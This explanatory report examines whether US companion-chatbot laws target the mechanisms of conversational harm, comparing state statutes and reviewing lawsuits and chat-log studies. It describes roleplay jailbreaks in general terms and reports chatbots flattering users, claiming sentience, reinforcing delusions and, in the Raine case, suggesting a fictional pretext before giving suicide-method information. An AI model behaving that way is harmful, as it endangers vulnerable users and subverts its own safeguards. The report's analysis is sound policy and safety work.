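# Do chatbot safety statutes target the mechanisms that cause conversational harm?

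## How does a chatbot conversation work, and where can a law intervene?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle many tasks. Companion chatbots, such as those on Replika and Character.AI, can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations, and some people use general-purpose assistants in the same way. Since 2025, US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. The first laws mostly require operators (the people or companies that make a chatbot available to users) to give notices and refer users in crisis to a hotline. California's Adam's Law and New York's Article 48, both from 2026, also regulate how a chatbot behaves toward minors. To judge whether such rules can prevent harm, a reader needs some knowledge of how a chatbot produces its replies and how a conversation can injure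 someone.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). The model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It writes by selecting a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. To turn this into a conversation, software alternates between the user's messages and the model's, and on every turn gives the model the whole conversation so far, along with the operator's instructions (the system prompt) (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Technological folie à deux*).

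A model's context window is all the text it can take into account when it writes its next reply. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to working memory. By mid-2026 the largest windows of Anthropic's models held a million tokens. Each reply is added to the window and becomes input for the next. So if a chatbot endorses a strange idea, its next reply continues a text that contains the endorsement. The model's accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary.

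Persistent memory is information from earlier conversations that a chatbot uses in later ones. The software stores it outside the model and puts relevant parts into the context window. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly kept what users asked it to keep, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats without being asked, so a new chat no longer starts fresh. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes a narrower store of short notes on earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern, such as suicide or violence.

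### How training shapes the reply

In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust its parameters to reduce its prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text. It can also play different characters by predicting what each might say (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis*, 2026).

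Post-training then teaches the model one character, the helpful AI assistant. A central part of this is preference training, in which people rate replies, or another AI model rates them against written principles, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of replies that rate well more likely. The ratings are a proxy for what the developer wants and can differ from it. People favour information that supports what they already believe, so a rater may reward a reply for agreeing with them. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a model can therefore learn to validate users because validation feels good to the raters, whether or not it serves the user. Developers also use other training methods. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it also trains Claude on data based on the company's own thinking about the model's ideal character.

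A classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot's language model and usually smaller, that scans a conversation for a particular kind of content. On Claude.ai, a classifier looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and brings up a banner with helplines. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that classifiers in ChatGPT block replies that go against the model's safety training. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that some content that should have been blocked was not, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

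### Four ways a chatbot's behaviour goes wrong

A failure mode is a documented, repeatable way in which a chatbot's behaviour goes wrong, and four of them matter most for the statutes.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users instead of telling them the truth or serving their interests. A sycophantic model often abandons a correct answer because the user objects to it.

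Persona drift happens when a model gradually departs, during a conversation, from the character and conduct that its training or instructions gave it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character, and that talking with emotionally vulnerable users is one cause of drift.

Long-context safety degradation means that a model's safeguards become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, giving an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

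A roleplay jailbreak presents a request as fiction or as a character's speech to get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. It exploits the model's ability to play characters, which the model has had since pretraining.

### What counts as conversational harm

Conversational harm is injury to a user or another person, such as self-harm, delusion, dependence or violence, that the content or course of a chatbot conversation helps cause. Judging whether a conversation helped cause an injury requires a comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers two. A person is harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been without the AI companion, or worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is more useful to lawmakers because most of the statutes leave the product on the market and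 try to change it. By that standard, a chatbot can help a lonely person on the whole and still harm them, if a better design would have left them better off.

Privacy breaches and help with crime fall outside the definition. An early taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), put leaks of private information under "information hazards" and deliberate misuse under "malicious uses", with a separate class for harms of human-computer interaction. A leaked chat log harms the user through the leak, regardless of how the conversation affected them. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack had that aim before the conversation began. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, make the same distinction between a user who sets out to hurt others and a user who "gets harmed in the process". Violence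 is a conversational harm if a man attacks a relative because of a delusion that grew in conversation with a chatbot, but not if he had already decided on the attack and wanted technical advice. Real cases may contain some of both.

The evidence for this class of harm is recent. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of published risk lists, reproduces a later version of the taxonomy. That version marks privacy leaks as "observed" but overreliance on human-like systems only as "anticipated". By 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues could cite lawsuits against major developers, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing.

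### From training to injury

The path from a developer's decisions to an injury has five links:

1. Training and design: the data, the ratings, the system prompt, the memory features, and commercial aims such as holding users' attention.
2. Model behaviour: what a reply contains, for instance flattery, a claim to have feelings, or instructions for self-harm.
3. The course of the conversation: how replies build on one another over hours or months.
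4. The user's beliefs and state: what the user comes to believe, feel and depend on.
5. Action: what the user then does, from withdrawing from friends to suicide or an attack on someone else.

Delusion and dependence are injuries that occur at the fourth link, so harm does not always require the fifth. Researchers have described two similar chains. Ibrahim and colleagues trace a path from a model's properties through its behaviour to its effects on people. Knox and colleagues draw a graph from causes, such as training for engagement, through the chatbot's traits to harms, and suggest that designers or policymakers could intervene at each cause. They acknowledge that most of the arrows in their graph are hypotheses.

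The third link is easy to overlook because no single reply reveals it. Messages that look harmless individually can do harm when repeated, and some behaviours appear only after several turns. For this reason, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) calls the harm from companion chatbots "interactional and longitudinal".

The user also influences the chatbot, because whatever the user comes to believe goes into their next message and so into the context window. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, with one copy playing a user who wonders whether coworkers left them out of lunch on purpose. The more paranoid either side's message was, the more paranoid the other's reply tended to be. This makes a feedback loop plausible, but it does not show how often one forms between a chatbot and a person, because no human took part and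 the researchers had told some of the chatbot copies to reinforce paranoia.

The fourth link varies a good deal from person to person. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and the association was stronger among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were also more likely to seek companionship there, so it is unclear from the survey whether the chatbot lowered anyone's well-being or unhappy people sought it out.

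An operator cannot see most of this, but it can see the chatbot's replies. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues for monitoring them because model behaviour is the link that developers control most directly. The Microsoft researchers built detectors for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, including claiming emotions and promising unconditional agreement. Measured against human labels and averaged over the eight behaviours, 86 per cent of the best detector's flags were correct, and it caught 76 per cent of the cases. A flag identifies a risk factor but does not show whether the user was harmed.

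### Where a law can act

| What the law regulates | Typical mandated measure | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the product | Age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor | Before the conversation: it keeps some people out |
| What the operator tells the user | AI-disclosure reminder, a notice that the user is talking to AI and not to a human | The user's beliefs and state |
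| What the model may say | A ban on a kind of output, such as encouragement of self-harm | Model behaviour |
| What happens in a crisis | Crisis referral, a message directing a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a hotline or similar service | The step from the user's state to action |
| How the operator tests the product | Multi-turn evaluation, a test that scores a model over a whole conversation instead of a single reply | Training and design |

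The link a law targets affects whether it changes the chatbot's replies. A reminder displayed beside the chat doesn't enter the context window, so it doesn't change the model's next reply. It can work only if the user notices it, thinks differently about the chatbot and acts accordingly. A ban on a kind of output changes the replies themselves, provided the operator can make the model comply by retraining it, rewriting the system prompt or blocking replies with a classifier. An operator that builds its chatbot on another company's model typically controls the system prompt and the classifier but not the training.

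Crisis referrals can come from different parts of the system. ChatGPT's referral is part of the model's trained behaviour, which OpenAI says can weaken in long conversations. Claude.ai has a classifier and a banner in addition to what the model writes. A law that requires only a referral lets the operator choose which part of the system provides it.

Rules that limit minors' access depend on knowing which users are minors. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be adults, asks them to confirm that they are, and uses classifiers to flag users who mention being minors in conversation. Strict rules can also backfire. Akpinar and colleagues warn that suppressing content outright may send users to less restrictive platforms.

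Testing rules do little unless the tests resemble the conversations in which people come to harm. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 per cent of multi-turn scenarios on the same subjects. The two tests used different cases, so conversation length alone may not explain the gap. Still, a regulator who asked only for single-message scores would not have seen the lower result.

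### When does a measure target a mechanism?

Two questions settle it. Which link in the chain does the measure act on? And is there evidence that acting there reduces harm?

Answering the first question means following the measure through the system, whatever purpose the legislature gave for it. The second is harder. The best evidence would compare outcomes for people who had the measure and similar people who did not, but much of the research measures the model instead. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, scores what it considers precursors of harm and notes that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments with people have shown that a behaviour affects them, an inexpensive test for the behaviour can stand in for measuring the effect. Until someone has done those experiments, a drop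 in the behaviour shows that the second link has changed, but not whether the fourth and fifth have.

Many of the measures do not yet have such evidence behind them, but that does not show that they fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early risk passing ineffective or even harmful rules, while those who wait leave people exposed. A measure that acts late in the chain can also be worth having. A hotline referral that prevents a suicide is valuable even if the chatbot remains just as sycophantic.

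## What do the statutes require?

By the end of October 2026, twelve US states had passed fourteen laws on companion chatbots, including two each in New York and California. All but one require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users in crisis to help. The exception is New York's Article 48, which covers only how a chatbot behaves toward minors.

### The first two laws

New York's first law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, passed with the state budget in May 2025 and took effect on 5 November 2025. The text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), imposes two duties, which apply to users of all ages. The companion must have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both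 at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The enacted text does not require the notice to describe the companion as unable to feel human emotions, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, lists this as a requirement.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. The operator must also have a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and includes a crisis referral. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made.

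SB 243 also gave operators extra duties toward users they knew to be minors. Operators had to tell these users that they were talking to AI, then remind them of it and suggest a break at least every three hours. They also had to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Apart from the suicide protocol, this rule on sexual content was the only part of either law that restricted what a chatbot could produce.

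### The laws of 2026

Counts of the states with such laws differ because lawyers made them at different times and used different definitions. In May 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) listed Connecticut as the seventh state, after New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve by 1 September, adding Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Nebraska and Rhode Island. National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026) also names Maine and Utah, but its list includes laws that require only disclosure of AI. Twelve states have companion laws. The two later laws, in New York and California, did not change that count because both states were already on the list.

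Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, opens with findings that companion chatbots can hold long, personalised conversations that may influence what users believe, feel and do. The bill requires a reminder every three hours, or every hour for minors, that the chatbot is not human, and bars chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. For minors, it also prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" and gives eight examples, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment, simulated distress when the user wants to leave, and encouragement to keep things from parents.

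Connecticut's SB 5 lists nearly the same eight techniques. Reports of its starting date conflict because its 39 sections take effect at different times between October 2026 and January 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains. The companion rules, in sections 4 to 6, all take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

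The enacted Connecticut law allows an operator to offer minors a companion if its measures to prevent the listed harmful interactions "meet or exceed industry standards". An operator whose safeguards meet that standard complies even if they could foreseeably fail now and then. Tobey and colleagues describe the law as stricter, forbidding operators to offer minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in those interactions.

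The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to use clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. For minors, the law also restricts simulated romance, simulated emotional dependence and reward systems that prolong use.

Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep nine kinds of output and five engagement techniques away from minors. One of the techniques is using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement. The bill takes effect on 1 July 2027, later than most.

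Colorado's HB 26-1263 applies to conversational AI more broadly. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages, must not offer points or rewards that encourage minors to engage, and must take measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The law took effect in August 2026, but these duties begin on 1 January 2027. In August, the state's attorney general proposed rules on what counts as reasonable measures. Under the proposal, this would depend on which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the operator tested them and fixed the problems it found. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence other states, which have no comparable guidance.

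Hawaii's law took effect when Governor Josh Green signed it on 14 July 2026. It requires AI companions to disclose that they are AI and to encourage users to take breaks during long conversations, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that cracks down on artificial intelligence* (2026). It also prohibits companions from posing as mental health professionals or generating content that encourages harming others. The laws in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues found that all four require AI disclosure and a crisis protocol, and that all except Rhode Island's add duties toward minors.

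### Adam's Law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which contains Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, less than a year after SB 243. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include romantic interest, claims to have emotions, disproportionate flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

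Connecticut and Georgia require operators to offer tools for managing a minor's screen time and account settings. Adam's Law also requires operators, unless a parent decides otherwise, to turn off persistent memory and push notifications for children, end a continuous session after an hour and limit use to two hours a day. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent who has a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Operators must also assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and larger operators must later undergo independent audits.

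### Does California leave a gap in 2027?

As written, SB 1119 removes SB 243's duties toward known minors six months before its own new protections for children begin. Its first section rewrites the part of SB 243 that contained those duties and leaves them out. That section has no delayed date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new protections begin on 1 July.

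For those six months, neither California statute will require operators to remind known minors every three hours that the chatbot is AI, suggest breaks, or take measures against sexually explicit images and prompts. The duty to tell every known minor that the chatbot is AI will also lapse. Operators will still have to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person would be misled, maintain a suicide protocol, and give a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Other laws, including criminal laws on sexual material, will continue to apply.

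The age rules also have no delayed start date, so from January operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those protections do not begin until July, so the age rules do not fill the gap. Another act amending the same section of the code could restore the old duties in the meantime.

In practice, many children may notice no difference. Washington and Connecticut will require hourly reminders for minors from 1 January, although Connecticut lets an operator display a permanent label instead. A company that runs one product nationwide therefore has a reason to keep showing reminders in California too, unlike a company that serves only California.

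### New York's Article 48

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse identifies the signed version as S9051B and its Assembly counterpart, A10379C. Article 48 leaves Article 47 in place, so the reminders and crisis referrals continue for users of all ages.

The new article in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits operators from providing twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. These include outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, outputs implying a personal relationship with the user, flattery or sycophancy, and outputs framed as the chatbot's own opinions. They also include using personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can add features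 by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. Operators must also withhold the features from any user they have not established is an adult through an approved method.

California requires reasonable measures to prevent the behaviours it lists, so one flattering reply to a child does not necessarily put an operator in breach. Article 48 has no such qualification and, read literally, prohibits a feature that produces flattery "at any point" in an interaction. An operator could argue that the law forbids design features and that an isolated bad reply is not one, but the text does not settle whether that is correct.

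### The main laws compared

| Law | Duties begin | Reminder | Crisis protocol | Rules on model behaviour | Whom it protects | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | At the start and every 3 hours | Detect and refer | None beyond the crisis protocol | All users | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If the chatbot could pass for human; every 3 hours for known minors until the end of 2026 | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer | Limits on sexual content for known minors until the end of 2026 | All users, with extra duties toward known minors in 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation |
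| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start and every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Detect and refer; prevent content encouraging or describing self-harm | No claims to be human; for minors, no sexual content or manipulative techniques | All users, minors more | Attorney general; people injured in their business or property |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 2027 | If the chatbot could pass for human; every 3 hours for minors, with a break prompt | Detect and refer; intervene further if the user persists | For minors, limits on romance, sexual content, simulated dependence, rewards and guilt | All users, minors more | Anyone injured by a violation |
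| Colorado HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | Repeated disclosure | Refer | No posing as a licensed professional; for minors, limits on rewards, sexual content and simulated dependence | All users, minors more | Attorney general |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 1 January 2027 | If the chatbot could pass for human: a permanent label, or notice at the start and every 3 hours (hourly for minors) | Detect and refer, including for imminent violence; refer again if the user persists | No claims to be human; for minors, a list of harmful and manipulative behaviour | All users, minors more | Attorney general only |
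| Georgia SB 540 | 1 July 2027 | At the start and every 3 hours; hourly for minors | Detect, refer and escalate | For minors, nine kinds of output and five techniques | All users, minors more | Attorney general |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Periodic; sessions of at most 1 hour by default | Refer; in imminent danger, notify a parent or connect to a helpline | Fourteen kinds of behaviour | Under-18s | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
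| New York Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | None | None | Twelve prohibited features | Under-18s | Attorney general |

### From notices to forbidden behaviour

The first laws mostly intervene late in the process that leads from training to injury. An operator could satisfy Article 47 without changing the model, by adding a timed notice, a classifier that detects suicidal messages and a banner with a hotline number.

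The lists of forbidden behaviour regulate the chatbot's replies directly. To comply, an operator must define excessive praise or simulated distress, measure how often its chatbot produces it, and reduce it. The memory rules in Adam's Law and Article 48 go further and restrict what a chatbot can carry from one conversation into the next. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told the Associated Press that the New York law is part of a move beyond disclosures and crisis protocols toward regulating design. She also warned that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

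The change makes compliance harder to verify. Anyone can use a clock to check whether a notice appears every three hours, but to find out whether a chatbot praises children too much, someone has to read many conversations and decide how much praise is excessive.

Adults gain much less from the shift. Washington and Connecticut bar a companion from telling an adult that it is human, and several states require measures against output that encourages suicide or self-harm. Colorado and Hawaii also restrict false professional claims. But these laws' rules on flattery, romance, guilt and emotional dependence protect only minors and adults whom an operator treats as minors because it has not established their age.

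### Penalties and the right to sue

The maximum penalties are hard to compare because the states count violations differently. Under Article 47, New York can seek up to $15,000 a day. Georgia can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation and counts every day and every affected user separately. Suppose an operator knowingly breaks one rule for ten days and affects 1,000 users each day. The maximum would be $150,000 in New York under Article 47 and $100 million in Georgia, although a Georgia court could award far less.

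Adam's Law sets penalties per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Article 48 allows up to $25,000 per violation but does not define what counts as a single violation. It also lets the attorney general seek damages, the operator's profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Colorado's penalty is $1,000 per violation with no cap on the total, according to the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026).

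Families have the clearest route to court in California and Oregon. SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 let a person injured by a violation recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum matters because psychological injury can be hard to value. Adam's Law sets no minimum. The child must have suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A family can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the forbidden behaviours, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

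Washington instead makes a violation an unfair practice under its Consumer Protection Act, which allows private suits only by people injured in their business or property. The act is therefore poorly suited to a child's psychological injury. Connecticut rules out private suits under its companion provisions and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Evidence will often decide these cases, and the operator holds most of it. Adam's Law therefore requires operators to keep records of certain conversations for at least three years. An operator must do this when it has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

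States can also sue under older, general consumer protection statutes, even if they have no companion chatbot law. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under theirs in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Laws on mental-health chatbots

A separate group of laws covers chatbots that offer or claim to offer mental health care. Utah, Nevada and Illinois passed the first three in 2025. Utah's HB 452 allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits advertising and the sale of users' data. Nevada's AB 406 forbids companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act goes furthest by reserving therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and supporting work but not to conduct therapy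 with clients.

Tobey and colleagues add Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont to this group. An act of the Colorado General Assembly also regulates therapists themselves, making failure to follow its rules on AI in psychotherapy a ground for discipline.

Whether these laws apply depends mainly on what a product is for or how a company presents it. They give less protection to someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant that nobody marketed as a therapist. Some companion laws provide part of that protection for minors. Adam's Law, for example, requires measures to stop a companion from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the companion is a regulated medical device designed for the purpose.

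### Federal and foreign rules

Congress has largely left chatbot regulation to the states. The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. A year later, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

A White House executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a law firm's analysis, points out that the order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can. The order still makes the laws' future less certain. Rules on what a chatbot may express are more vulnerable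 to a free-speech challenge than a requirement to show a hotline number, though a court could uphold both.

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main rule on this point, resembles the notice requirement in SB 243. It requires providers to design systems that tell people they are interacting with AI, unless that is already obvious. It does not require systems to repeat the notice every few hours.

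In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more interventionist rules for human-like AI services. The draft called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companionship services. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user expressed a clear intention to commit suicide. Washington and Georgia, by contrast, let the operator choose between an automated response and one that involves a person.

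## What evidence shows that chatbot conversations cause harm?

The best-documented cases are the deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Both families sued, and their court papers quote the teenagers' conversations with chatbots at length but mainly give the families' side. California named Adam's Law after Raine.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, then rated for ages 12 and over, in April 2023. He died in February 2024, and that October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired the founders. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead.

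Setzer talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to imitations of *Game of Thrones* characters. Some of these conversations were romantic and sexual. A character based on Daenerys Targaryen asked him to stay loyal to her and ignore other women. Within months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left the school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

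On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, the character urged him to come. He killed himself moments later.

None of those last messages mentions death. They are recognizable as a warning only when read with earlier ones, such as his promise to "keep living and trying to get back to you". A classifier that checked single messages for explicit talk of suicide could have missed them.

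The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let the product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial of whether the app caused Setzer's death. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

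### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, he told ChatGPT in late autumn that he felt lonely and empty, and in December that it calmed him to know he could commit suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT began giving him information about methods in January.

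His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. By March he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. He told it about several suicide attempts. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it. It later offered to help him write a letter to his parents, and in their last conversation it gave him technical feedback on his preparations.

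By his parents' count, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second figure may include replies that referred him to a suicide hotline, so it could overstate the number of harmful replies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and that the company never stopped a conversation. If so, detection mostly worked and the failure was in OpenAI's response, although the parents say the system gave his final photograph a risk score of zero.

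According to the complaint, in March 2025 ChatGPT offered to help Raine if he was asking about suicide methods "from a writing or world-building angle". It first answered his next question with crisis resources, then gave him the information after he replied that he was building a character. This was a simple roleplay jailbreak, except that ChatGPT had suggested the pretext itself.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company wrote in its answer to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later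 chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The two accounts agree on some facts. In their complaint, the parents quote Raine telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they acknowledge that it sometimes offered crisis resources. The main dispute is whether its other replies made a suicidal boy more likely to die. A hundred referrals to crisis resources do not settle that, since a chatbot can give a hotline number and dangerous information in the same conversation.

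Families' lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths were before a San Francisco court in November 2026, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

### Adults with delusions

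Allan Brooks alleges in his *Amended Complaint* (2025) that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into delusions that cost him money and damaged his reputation. If his allegations are true, the chatbot helped start his crisis.

A second case concerns a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who believed he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. The *Complaint* (2026), filed by his former girlfriend, alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o reinforced this belief and told him that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. She also alleges that he used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). The suit therefore involves both conversational harm, through the reinforced belief, and ordinary misuse,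 through the false reports.

### Chat logs and reports from people who say they were harmed

Complete chat logs let researchers count how often something happens, which isn't possible from only the messages that lawyers choose to quote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm they linked to a chatbot, or whose families had shared their logs. Many of the 19 came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

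The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. They used a language model to assign codes to every message, based on that message and the three before it. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's coding matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. Two researchers checked by hand every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent.

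| Chatbot behaviour | How often it appeared |
|---|---|
| Any of six sycophantic behaviours | More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages |
| Attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages |
| Claiming or implying that it was sentient | 21.2 per cent of chatbot messages |
| Discouraging self-harm or referring the user to help | After 56.4 per cent of suicidal messages |
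| Encouraging or facilitating self-harm | After 9.9 per cent of suicidal messages |
| Discouraging violence | After 16.7 per cent of violent messages |
| Encouraging or facilitating violence | After 17 or 33 per cent of violent messages (the paper gives both figures) |

The sycophancy figure is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because one of the six behaviours it counts is summarising what the user has just said. This behaviour appeared in 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages, and good listeners do it too. Telling users that their ideas have historic importance is harder to defend.

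*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases in less detail. It analyses 185 written reports that the Human Line Project gathered through an online form. People who said a chatbot had harmed them wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the rest. Raters with clinical experience found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all reports described social isolation, and four described a death by suicide.

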